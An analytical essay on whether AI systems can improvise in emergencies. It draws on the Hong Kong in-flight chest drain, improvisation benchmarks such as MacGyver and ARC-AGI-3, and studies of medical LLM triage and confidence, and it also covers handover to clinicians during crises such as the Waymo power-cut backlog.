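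Improvising has five parts: noticing that the plan has failed, seeing new uses for what is at hand, judging the risk, acting, and correcting what goes wrong. A person or an AI system can be good at one and bad at another. For example, a doctor might think of a clever use for a coat hanger, but twenty minutes too late because she was slow to notice that the plan had failed.

Improvisation overlaps with creativity but isn't the same. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha et al., 2026) defines creative intelligence as the ability to produce novel yet useful solutions under constraints. An architect can do that over several months and revise the drawings, but an improviser has to act soon with whatever is in reach, and the solution has to work but doesn't have to be novel.

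A hospital that switches to its backup generator in a crisis is following a contingency plan, not improvising. If the generator can't run the sterilisers, as in Haiti, and the staff use a bucket of antiseptic instead, they are improvising.

### The chest drain on the Hong Kong flight

In his Doximity essay, Torres also describes a surgeon on an airliner who treated a collapsed lung with "a knife, fork, and coat hanger sterilized in cognac". The surgeon's own account, *Managing in flight emergencies* (Wallace, 1995), is more informative about what the improvisation required.

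A 39-year-old woman fell off a motorcycle before a flight from Hong Kong to London. Two doctors on board, Tom Wong and an orthopaedic surgeon named Wallace, thought her forearm was broken and splinted it after take-off. More than an hour into the flight, she developed pain on the left side of her chest, and Wallace suspected broken ribs. He prepared a painkiller, but when he came back with it she was struggling to breathe. The engines were too loud for him to listen to her chest, but he could see that her windpipe had shifted to the right.

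That is a sign of *tension pneumothorax*, in which air leaks from a damaged lung, gets trapped in the chest and presses on the lungs and heart. It can kill within minutes. Flying makes it worse, because trapped gas expands by about 30% at normal cabin pressure. The treatment is to let the air out through a tube without letting any back in.

Wallace asked the captain for medical advice from the ground, but it wasn't immediately available. According to Deseret News, Wallace said afterwards that the aircraft's medical kit was well equipped for births and urinary blockages but had nothing for inserting a chest drain. It did contain a scalpel, scissors, a local anaesthetic and a urinary catheter. The table shows how the doctors improvised the rest of the equipment.

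| Task | Usual equipment | What the doctors used | Known fact behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the air out | Chest tube | Urinary catheter and oxygen tubing | Air will flow through any open tube |
| Push a soft tube through the chest wall | Trocar, a stiff pointed rod | Modified coat hanger | A rod inside a soft tube stiffens it |
| Stop air returning | Underwater-seal bottle | Water bottle with two holes in the cap | Air can bubble out through water but can't come back in |
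| Disinfect the rod | Hospital disinfectant | Brandy | Alcohol kills many germs |
| Keep the area clean | Sterile drapes | Heated hand towels | Heat kills germs |

The facts in the last column were already well known. Surgeons had used underwater seals since the nineteenth century, and trauma courses already taught doctors to release trapped air high on the front of the chest, the place Wallace chose. But the combination was new, and the doctors had to work it out using what was on the plane. They seem to have done so partly by trial and error, since The Herald reports that they tried the catheter first and found it too flexible.

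The air came out as soon as they connected the drain, and within five minutes the patient had almost fully recovered. Eight hours later she was in pain and short of breath again. Wallace found her sitting on the toilet with the bottle on a high shelf. Water from it had siphoned into her chest. He put the bottle on the floor, and the water drained back out. This fix also relied on standard knowledge, since every nurse who looks after a drainage bottle is taught that it must stay below the chest.

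An LLM could have helped with some of this. Neither doctor could work out the percentage strength of the anaesthetic, which contained 100 mg in 10 ml. A current LLM would almost certainly give the right answer, 1%, and might also have warned them about the bottle. But somebody still had to look at the windpipe, and a chatbot running in a distant data centre would have been as hard to reach as the doctors on the ground.

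Torres leaves out the bottle, without which air could have flowed back into the chest. He also calls the coat hanger a "stent", a device that stays in the body, but it only stiffened the catheter while it was being inserted. His account includes a knife and fork, which Wallace doesn't mention, but The Herald says they held the incision open.

### An argument that machines can't improvise

Torres writes that AI algorithms "rely on predefined patterns and learned data" and may struggle when a situation departs from their training. Set out in steps, the argument is:

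1. A trained system can produce only what its training supports.
2. A real shock needs a response that existing knowledge does not contain.
3. So a trained system cannot produce that response.

The conclusion follows only if "supports" and "contain" have matching meanings. If both refer to complete answers already written down, the second premise is often true, since nobody had published instructions for a chest drain made from those objects. But the first premise is false, because LLMs routinely write things that don't appear in their training data. If an aircraft carries 40 usable items, there are 91,390 ways to choose four of them. Hardly any of those sets will have appeared together in a medical text, but a model that has learned what each item is like can still compare the sets. Whether it would choose a good one is a harder question, which isn't part of the argument.

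If the two words also cover whatever someone could work out by combining known facts, the first premise becomes much more plausible, though it is about as true of doctors. But the second premise then means that no combination of known facts would be enough, and the chest drain is a counterexample. So is another of Torres's cases, a woman who made protective clothing from garbage bags and duct tape during the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic. Everyone already knew that plastic keeps fluids out. Torres also notes that successful improvisations often become standard practice, in which case textbooks have an answer to the next shock of the same kind.

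Responding well to some unexpected events requires a fact that nobody has yet, such as whether baricitinib or hydroxychloroquine would work against COVID-19 when the pandemic began. Doctors have no advantage over a machine in such cases, because they lack the fact too.

A narrower version of the first premise is harder to dismiss. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that reasoning models can automate work only in fields where the underlying model has enough knowledge and its answers can be checked exactly. Medicine meets the first condition fairly well, but there is no exact way to check a plan for a makeshift chest drain. The paper adds that human reasoning isn't limited by knowledge of a field. That seems too strong, at least for medicine, because a passenger who had never heard of a pneumothorax could hardly have worked out how to make a chest drain with a coat hanger.

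### Everyday problems with unusual tools

If most improvisations recombine known facts, it matters how well LLMs do that. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) presents 1,683 everyday problems that GPT-4 drafted and people checked. In one, a hotel guest wants to reheat a pizza using what's in the room, including foil, an electric kettle and an iron that mustn't touch the food. GPT-4 proposed steaming the pizza over boiling water. A human participant wrapped it in foil and ironed it, which is quicker. About 22% of the problems have no solution, and the right answer to those is to explain why.

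The researchers gave 323 of the problems to GPT-4 and to 252 people in Britain, and other people graded the answers. The first three rows of the table show results for a single answer to each problem.

| Result | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a workable solution | 60.3% | 55.2% |
| Correctly explained that there was none | 2.1% | 9.9% |
| Total correct | 62.4% | 65.1% |
| Best of several answers was correct | 92.3% | 98.8% |

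GPT-4 found workable solutions slightly more often than people did, and people scored higher overall only because they were better at recognising impossible problems. That ability would matter on an aircraft, where ten minutes spent on a device that can't work might be better used diverting to the nearest airport. The last row shows how much depends on choosing between suggestions, which matters at a bedside because a good fourth idea is of little use if the staff have already tried the first.

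Tian and colleagues also examined 200 unworkable answers from GPT-4. The most common error was using a tool in a way that wouldn't physically work, such as stapling duct tape to broken glasses. Other answers relied on tools that weren't available. Asking GPT-4 to check each step and revise its plan reduced the number of unworkable answers.

These results are from 2023, and CreativityBench tested newer models on a stricter task. Qian and colleagues had GPT-5.2 catalogue about 3,800 household objects, listing each one's parts and the parts' properties and possible uses. GPT-5.2 then started from an unusual use, such as opening a sealed box with the tip of a key, and wrote a scenario that called for it. A model scores only if it names both the intended object and part. GPT-5.2 named the right object in 52% of about 14,000 tasks, but the right object and part in only 18%. Qwen3-32B, an open model,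 reached 62% and 26%.

GPT-5.2's score of 18% may understate how often it can improvise, because each task has only one accepted answer, which an LLM judged to be the best. For example, if the accepted answer were the long straight side of a coat hanger, the hook would be marked wrong even if a surgeon could use either. No people took the test, so there is no human score for comparison.

When the models found the intended part, another LLM rated their plans for feasibility. GPT-5.2's plans averaged 4.4 out of 5, and Qwen3-32B's averaged 3.2. Qwen3-32B spotted the unusual use more often but was worse at planning what to do with it, a difference that a single score for improvisation would hide.

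*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) extends this kind of test to pictures. It warns that models may suggest a plausible use for an object without checking that it has the necessary properties. On the Hong Kong flight, a model might have recommended a coat hanger without checking whether it was wire or plastic.

### Changing the world without warning

Someone solving a MacGyver problem already knows that the usual tool is missing, but in a real emergency, the responder has to notice that the plan has failed. DARPA studied this problem from 2019 to 2023 in its SAIL-ON programme. The programme defined novelty as a situation that violates the assumptions in an agent's model of the world, according to *NovPhy* (2023).

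*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley et al., 2025) describes the method. Ten teams built agents, and six others invented changes to the agents' environments, which included Monopoly, Minecraft and image recognition. In chess, for example, the rooks and bishops might swap places, or captured pieces might return after a delay. DARPA kept the two groups apart so that the agents' designers couldn't prepare for specific changes.

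*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes a version of Monopoly in which each trial begins normally, but the rules change at the tenth game and stay changed. Some changes are obvious, and others, such as a loaded die, are subtle. The agent has to signal when it is confident that something is different and keep winning.

Suppose an ordinary agent wins 60% of its games before the change and 32% after it, while an adaptive agent wins 48% after it. One SAIL-ON measure divides the adaptive agent's later score by the ordinary agent's earlier one, which gives 48/60, or 0.8. Another divides the adaptive agent's later score by the two agents' combined later score, which gives 48/(48 + 32), or 0.6. A score above 0.5 on the second measure means the adaptive agent did better after the change.

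Adapting to a change did not depend directly on noticing it. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluator's results for one Monopoly agent. For one group of changes, the agent had a detection score of 32% but won 82% of its games. For another, its detection score was 48% but it won 29%, barely above the 25% that equally good players would each expect to win. Holder and colleagues explain that some agents cope because their method doesn't rely on whatever has changed. Similarly, a nurse who counts tablets by hand will carry on as usual when the barcode scanner fails.

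That is encouraging for medicine, because a robust method may protect patients even when nobody knows what is wrong. It wouldn't have helped Wallace, who had to notice that his patient was deteriorating before he could do anything useful. The agents could also have dozens of games to adjust, while he had one patient. The programme's scores for the first 10% of attempts after a change better reflect his situation. None of the tasks involved treating patients, and the programme ended before today's LLM agents existed, so its method is now more useful than its scores.

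### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that tests current models on unfamiliar tasks. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few keys to press or cells to click, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game different from existing ones. They keep most of the games private.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered a game only if at least two of them completed it. So the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game can be solved by some people, though a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

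The score for each level is the human number of actions divided by the model's, squared. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. When the games came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

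Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which saves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. On the standard harness, the model has to write notes for itself. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the harness that saves reasoning, well above its best result on the standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model. Keeping track of what it has already tried evidently matters a great deal, and a hospital tool that starts afresh with every question might do much worse than the model's best score suggests.

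The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is strong evidence that these systems can do more than repeat stored answers, but some of the rise may come from practice on similar games. The ARC-AGI-3 paper explains that developers can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on them, and the test's designers believe this happened with the two earlier versions. For instance, Gemini 3 used the test's number code for colours although the prompt didn't include it. To limit this kind of practice, the designers made the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones. ARC Prize doesn't report which games, if any, OpenAI used to train Astra.

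On the harness that saves its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it didn't need extensive trial and error. That matters for medicine because a game offers quick, safe feedback and a bedside doesn't. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that a program could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game in a 2025 preview of the test, which is more trial and error than a patient could survive.

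The quality of the feedback is a better objection than the quantity. In these games the same action in the same position always has the same effect, and the player sees it at once. At worst, a mistake loses the level, and some games have an undo button. On the aircraft, Wallace learned within five minutes that the drain worked, but he could have killed the patient by trying it. The fault in the bottle's position took eight hours to appear, and an infection from the coat hanger might have taken days. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent how open-ended the real world is.

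Feedback in a disaster is slow and dangerous, which is a good reason not to treat a score on ARC-AGI-3 as a forecast of performance there. This doesn't show that clinicians would do better, because they get the same feedback and have few chances to practise.

### Famous successes and forgotten failures

If an LLM is given the Hong Kong flight as a test of improvisation and suggests a catheter and a coat hanger, it may be repeating the published solution, because the case has been in medical journals, newspapers and encyclopaedias for three decades. This is *contamination*, the presence of a test's answers in the training data. The bucket of antiseptic in Haiti has the same problem, since Torres has published it.

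A model could also have learned the wrong version of the story. New Statesman's account includes the coat hanger, the catheter and the brand of cognac but, like Torres's, omits the water bottle. An LLM trained mostly on retellings like these might describe a drain with no seal. Changing the case is a better test than repeating it. If the patient's windpipe is central and she is wheezing on both sides, she probably has asthma, and a model that still suggests the coat hanger is matching a pattern. mARC used traps of this kind to test diagnosis.

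Doctors are much less likely to publish failed improvisations than successful ones, which distorts the training data and people's opinion of doctors. Suppose doctors attempt 100 makeshift chest drains and 30 work. If they publish 15 of the successes and 2 of the failures, the published success rate is 88%, almost three times the true one. Wallace's report is unusual because it describes what went wrong afterwards. Torres doesn't say how many of the patients in Haiti developed infections after surgery with instruments from the bucket. Without such figures, nobody knows what success rate an AI system would have to beat.

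### Having the idea and carrying it out

A text-only LLM could at best contribute ideas and warnings to the operation on the aircraft. It couldn't feel how hard to push the catheter or see that somebody had moved the bottle. Wallace and Wong also had to explain the operation to a frightened patient who was too ill to give written consent.

Carrying out a plan often reveals what is wrong with it, as when the catheter proved too flexible. Someone acting on an LLM's suggestion would have to report each problem and wait for a revised plan. The delay might be acceptable when making a splint but not when a patient can't breathe. The person must also be skilled enough to carry out the advice. A list of possible substitutes could be all that an experienced surgeon without equipment needs, but it might encourage an untrained passenger to attempt an operation that would kill the patient.

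### A fair test

A fair test would use cases that no model could have seen. Clinicians who have worked in disasters could supply unpublished cases or invent new ones, and other experts would check that the answers aren't already in a field manual. As in SAIL-ON, the people who write the cases should have no contact with those who build the models. Some cases should have no workable solution. In others, the normal procedure should still be possible, so that a model gets no credit for improvising unnecessarily.

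Models and clinicians would receive the same description, list of objects and time limit of a few minutes. A third group would consist of clinicians working with a model's help, since that is the most likely use. The case would start as routine and go wrong partway through without an announcement, for example when the oxygen supply fails. Each participant would have to commit to a first answer.

Technicians would then build each proposed device from the written instructions and try it on a mannequin, without knowing who had proposed it. This would separate the quality of the idea from the skill needed to build it. They would also run the device for several hours and move the mannequin around, because a drain that works for five minutes may fail when the patient goes to the toilet. The score would count harm as well as success, and giving ordinary supportive care while waiting for help would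 be scored as one of the options.

The test would need many cases. With 100 cases and a true success rate of 60%, chance alone could easily produce a result anywhere from 50% to 70%, too wide a range to distinguish a good model from an average doctor. Each case would also work only until someone published it, because models trained later could learn the answer.

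## Knowing when to stop and hand over to a person

The usual safeguard for medical AI is to pass cases the system can't handle to a clinician, so that it doesn't have to improvise. This works only if the system detects that a case is beyond it and a clinician is free to take over. In a disaster, even a system that is excellent at detecting such cases could fail because every clinician is busy.

### Detecting an unfamiliar case

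*Out-of-distribution detection* means checking whether a new case resembles the training data before relying on the system's answer. One common method calculates how far the patient is from the average training patient, taking into account which measurements usually rise and fall together. Suppose a model uses temperature and pulse. Let u be the patient's temperature and v the pulse, each counted in standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) above or below the average. If the two have a correlation of r, the squared distance is

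d² = (u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²)

Pulse usually rises with temperature, so suppose their correlation, r, is 0.6. A patient whose temperature and pulse are both 2 standard deviations above average has a d² of 5. If the temperature is the same but the pulse is 2 standard deviations below average, d² is 20. With a cut-off of 10, which about 7 in 1,000 ordinary patients would exceed, the system would flag only the second patient. Neither reading is very rare alone, but the combination is, and doctors recognise it as a possible sign of typhoid.

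This method assesses one patient at a time, unlike the monitoring systems that compare whole groups. Both can miss a new disease if its measurements look like those of an ordinary infection.

The method is harder to apply to an LLM. Its training data is too large and varied for anyone to describe an average case, and a patient with a new disease may describe it in ordinary words, such as "fever, cough and tired".

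### Setting a confidence threshold

Another approach is *abstention* by a confidence threshold. The system answers when its confidence is above a chosen level and otherwise passes the case to a person. The table shows a hypothetical system that receives 1,000 cases a day.

| Rule | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Cases passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 74 | 7.4% | 0 |
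| Answer at 70% confidence or more | 950 | 54 | 5.7% | 50 |
| Answer at 95% confidence or more | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 400 |

A stricter threshold for handing cases to clinicians reduces errors, but preventing each additional error takes more reviews. If clinicians get every case right, the first 50 reviews prevent 20 mistakes, or one for every 2.5 reviews. The next 350 prevent 42, or about one for every eight.

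The best threshold for handing over a case depends on the harm a mistake would do and the burden of a review. If the harm is ten times the burden, the system should pass on any case with more than a 10% chance of error. If clinicians become so scarce that the burden of each review triples, the threshold rises to 30%. So in a shock it can be right to let the system answer cases it would normally pass on, just as it can be right to withhold a scarce antibiotic. But this calculation assumes that the system's estimates of its chance of error are well calibrated, and a shock can easily make them inaccurate.

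### Why confidence can stay high

A model's confidence depends on its formula, which may have no term for how unfamiliar a case is. Suppose a risk score uses one blood marker, x, to calculate the log-odds z = −4 + 0.02x, and all the training patients had values between 50 and 300. At 300, z is 2 and the predicted risk is 88%. At 1,000, z is 16 and the risk is 99.99999%. The patient may be extremely ill, or the laboratory may have reported the result in different units. The training data cover neither possibility, yet the prediction is closer to certainty than for any training patient.

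Neural networks can behave the same way. In 2019, Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that for a widely used type of network, multiplying the values of almost any input by a large enough number pushes the network's confidence towards 100%. Developers can reduce the problem by adding a separate distance check, or by training the network on examples of unfamiliar inputs, though those examples may not resemble the unfamiliar inputs that come up in use.

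An LLM can state its confidence, but it generates that statement in the same way as the rest of its answer, so the stated confidence has to be tested against how often the model is right.

### An invented organ and unanswerable questions

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) wrote an exam about an invented organ, the Glianorex, to guarantee that the subject was unfamiliar. A physician made up its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the physician's notes into a textbook of about 35,000 words, and together the two models wrote 488 four-option questions in English.

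The LLMs, mostly from 2023 and 2024, took the exam without having seen the textbooks, but still averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who answered a sample of 100 questions each scored 27%, about what guessing would give. Griot and colleagues found that the models often relied on superficial clues, exam technique and made-up reasoning. The clues probably exist because LLMs wrote the questions.

The result shows that a model can pick the right option without any knowledge of the subject, so a high exam score is poor evidence that it would stop when it should. It doesn't show that the models would still have chosen an option if they could have replied that there is no such organ. They had no way to give that reply, because the scoring software compared the probabilities a model gave to the four options and took the highest as its answer.

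A different exam, MetaMedQA, lets models decline to answer. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs often failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge or to identify questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. A preprint, *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), tested two OpenAI models on the same 1,373 questions.

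| Measure | gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Recognised that no listed option was right | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognised that a question was unanswerable | 25.9% | 56.2% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy was 23 points for gpt-4.1-nano and 6 for gpt-5.5. A randomly chosen right answer would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 58% of the time for gpt-4.1-nano and 82% for gpt-5.5, so a confidence threshold would be much more useful with the newer model. Some of this difference reflects size, because gpt-4.1-nano is very small. But gpt-5.5 still missed 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its wrong answers had high average confidence.

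*I Invented a Headache to Test AI. Here's What I Found* describes a less formal test, in which the physician Bobby Dubois asked ChatGPT about hand pain and a severe headache, neither of which he had. It gave him lists of advice without asking any questions, and one reply suggested lying down in a dark room, which would be dangerous for someone with a brain bleed. When he told it to ask everything it needed before replying, it did. He invented symptoms rather than a disease, and he doesn't give the model's version or say how often he repeated the test. His experience suggests the model could recognise missing facts but didn't look for them by default.

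### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

When members of the public use a chatbot on their own, it hands a case over by telling them to see a doctor or go to an emergency department. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

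The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses. In each prompt, they told the chatbot to answer with one of four letters, ranging from "monitor at home" to "go to the ER now", even if it would normally ask questions. Three physicians set the correct answers.

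In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Half of the emergency responses were to versions without any measurements, although Dubois writes that the researchers entered complete information. But missing measurements don't explain the errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues report in their supplementary tables that, for a young diabetic with ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), ChatGPT Health made the mistake in five of 16 responses with laboratory results and in none of the 16 without them. In some of the mistaken replies, it described normal kidney results as reassuring.

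All 64 responses came from two scenarios, and the other one, an asthma attack, accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. ChatGPT Health made no mistakes in 128 responses to four classic emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. Combining the two sets lowers the error rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure measures the danger to the public, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. A reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) made a similar objection and added that the 960 responses weren't really 960 separate tests, since most of the variations hardly affected the advice.

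The chatbot's stated confidence would have been little help in deciding which answers to check. In reply to the same reviewer, the researchers reported that this confidence averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for incorrect ones. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen correct answer would have a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 61% of the time. When they compared answers to the same vignette, the researchers found no significant link between confidence and accuracy.

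ChatGPT Health also has a built-in handover, a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. In a further test with seven scenarios, the banner appeared for only four of the 14 versions. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when blood results were left out and in none of the 16 when normal results were included, although normal blood results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. By Ramaswamy and colleagues' counts, the banner appeared in 17% of responses for patients who had a method in mind and 20% for the others. They call the pattern inverted because the first figure is lower, but the difference is small, so "inconsistent" is a better description.

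### A retest in different formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the test itself caused many of the errors. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on one variant of each of the 60 vignettes, and changed the wording and the answer format. When a model replied in free text, two LLMs converted its advice into one of the four letters. The table gives the results for the emergency vignettes.

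| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation and confidence | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 20.8% |

The 50% is weaker confirmation of the original result than it appears. All of those low ratings were for advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the replies about ketoacidosis typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to an emergency department if a ketone test was high or they couldn't do one. The scale has no category for such advice. About 60% of all the free-text replies to rewritten cases made urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

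Fraile Navarro and colleagues make a good case that the format affects the score. They can't show that ChatGPT Health's 52% was an artefact of the format, because they didn't test ChatGPT Health and used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. The models they did test may simply be better. On the original prompts, all eight of those models' errors came from the version of the asthma case without measurements.

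The correct answer for the asthma case is also disputed. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay. But the patient can still speak in full sentences, and the clinician who checked the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible choice. If that clinician is right, most of the 33 answers counted as mistakes weren't mistakes, though the five for ketoacidosis still were.

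Newer models have made similar mistakes on other cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a blinded comparison of three models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

### When every case becomes unusual at once

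Suppose a hospital uses the invented system with the 70% threshold. On a normal day, the system hands 50 of its 1,000 cases to ten clinicians, who review five each. At ten minutes a case, that takes each clinician 50 minutes. If each can spare two hours a day, the team can review 120 cases, more than twice the usual number.

This looks very safe if each case has an independent 5% chance of being too difficult. The daily number of such cases would then have a standard deviation of about 7 and would exceed 75 on fewer than one day in a thousand.

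In an epidemic, the cases are difficult for the same reason. Suppose the system hands over 40% of them, or 400, and half the clinicians are ill. Each of the other five has 80 cases to review, which would take more than 13 hours. If they do nothing but reviews for eight hours, they can get through 240. The remaining 160 have to wait until the next day, when another 400 arrive.

Better detection of unfamiliar cases makes this problem worse because the system hands more of them to clinicians. A system that didn't recognise the new cases as unfamiliar would keep passing on about 50 a day, which staff could manage, but it would get many of the others wrong. Recognising all of them would give staff more cases than they could handle. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance what happens to a case while it waits. If the system withholds advice on 160 patients, the most urgent may be at the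 bottom of the list.

Sorting the queue by urgency would help, as long as the system can still judge urgency. Grouping similar cases would also help. If 200 of the 400 patients have the same unexplained pneumonia, a senior doctor could write one temporary rule for all of them instead of making 200 separate decisions.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

An example of this failure comes from outside medicine. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that up to 130,000 customers lost power and that driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

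The cars' rule was to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that its choice is safe. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and instructed its cars to pull over.

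Waymo didn't report in its account how many requests the cars made, how many people answered them or how long the cars waited. Local officials described the consequences at a later hearing. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires. The same surge also slowed answers on the backup hotline that emergency crews use to reach Waymo.

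Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. It was reasonable for each car to stop and request help in an uncertain situation, but many stopped cars can block a city. Stanford CIS, a university centre that studies technology and law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings argues that regulators need rules for how companies use remote assistance.

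Waymo's main remedy is to send its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In effect, this lowers the threshold for acting without help. This makes sense because the cars already had a workable rule and were requesting confirmation only as a precaution. A hospital could do the same for a familiar emergency, such as a shortage of IV fluids, but couldn't have done so in the first weeks of COVID-19, when nobody knew the right rule.

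The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because a patient waiting for a review doesn't block others the way a stopped car does. But nothing suggests that Waymo had lost half its staff, and the increase in requests was enough to cause the backlog.

### Whether clinicians keep the skill to take over

A clinician who takes over also has to be able to do the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the routine practice people need to step in when it fails. In the staffing example, the clinicians review 50 difficult cases a day and rarely see the other 950, but they have to handle all 1,000 if the system breaks down.

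The best-known medical evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors then used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

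Before the centres had AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they had become used to AI, they found one in only 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it. That is six fewer patients in every 100, although the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about two to ten. All 19 doctors were experienced, which makes the result more worrying.

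The study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Doctors may miss more simply because they are examining far more patients. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have been less attentive when they expected the software to help, a habit that might be easier to reverse.

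A stronger study would randomly assign some centres to start using AI later, then compare how all the doctors perform without it over several years. Until then, the Polish result is a reason to measure unaided performance regularly, but not a reliable estimate of how much skill doctors lose.

### When the system doesn't run at all

An LLM in a distant data centre can't even pass a case on if the hospital has lost power or its internet connection. An earthquake can cut both together, for weeks, just as casualties arrive. If the hospital's power, its connection and the data centre each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the AI is unavailable for about 26 hours a year. But that calculation, like the staffing plan, wrongly assumes that failures have separate causes.

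Hospitals can lose their computers without a natural disaster. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Jeffrey Tully and colleagues later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined. Medical AI that runs on a hospital's computers or draws on its electronic records would stop working in such an outage.

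A model that runs on a local computer doesn't need an internet connection. With each parameter compressed to 4 bits, an LLM with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. One with 120 billion needs about 60 gigabytes. The smaller model is easier to keep running but may be less reliable, as Llama 3.1 8B was in the earlier test with irrelevant details. A laptop still needs charging, and neither model could look up a recent outbreak report while offline.

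A hospital could test its dependence on AI by switching the system off for one ordinary shift, with extra staff on hand. This would show how many cases clinicians can handle unaided and whether staff can find the paper forms. It would also give clinicians practice at the routine work the system normally does.
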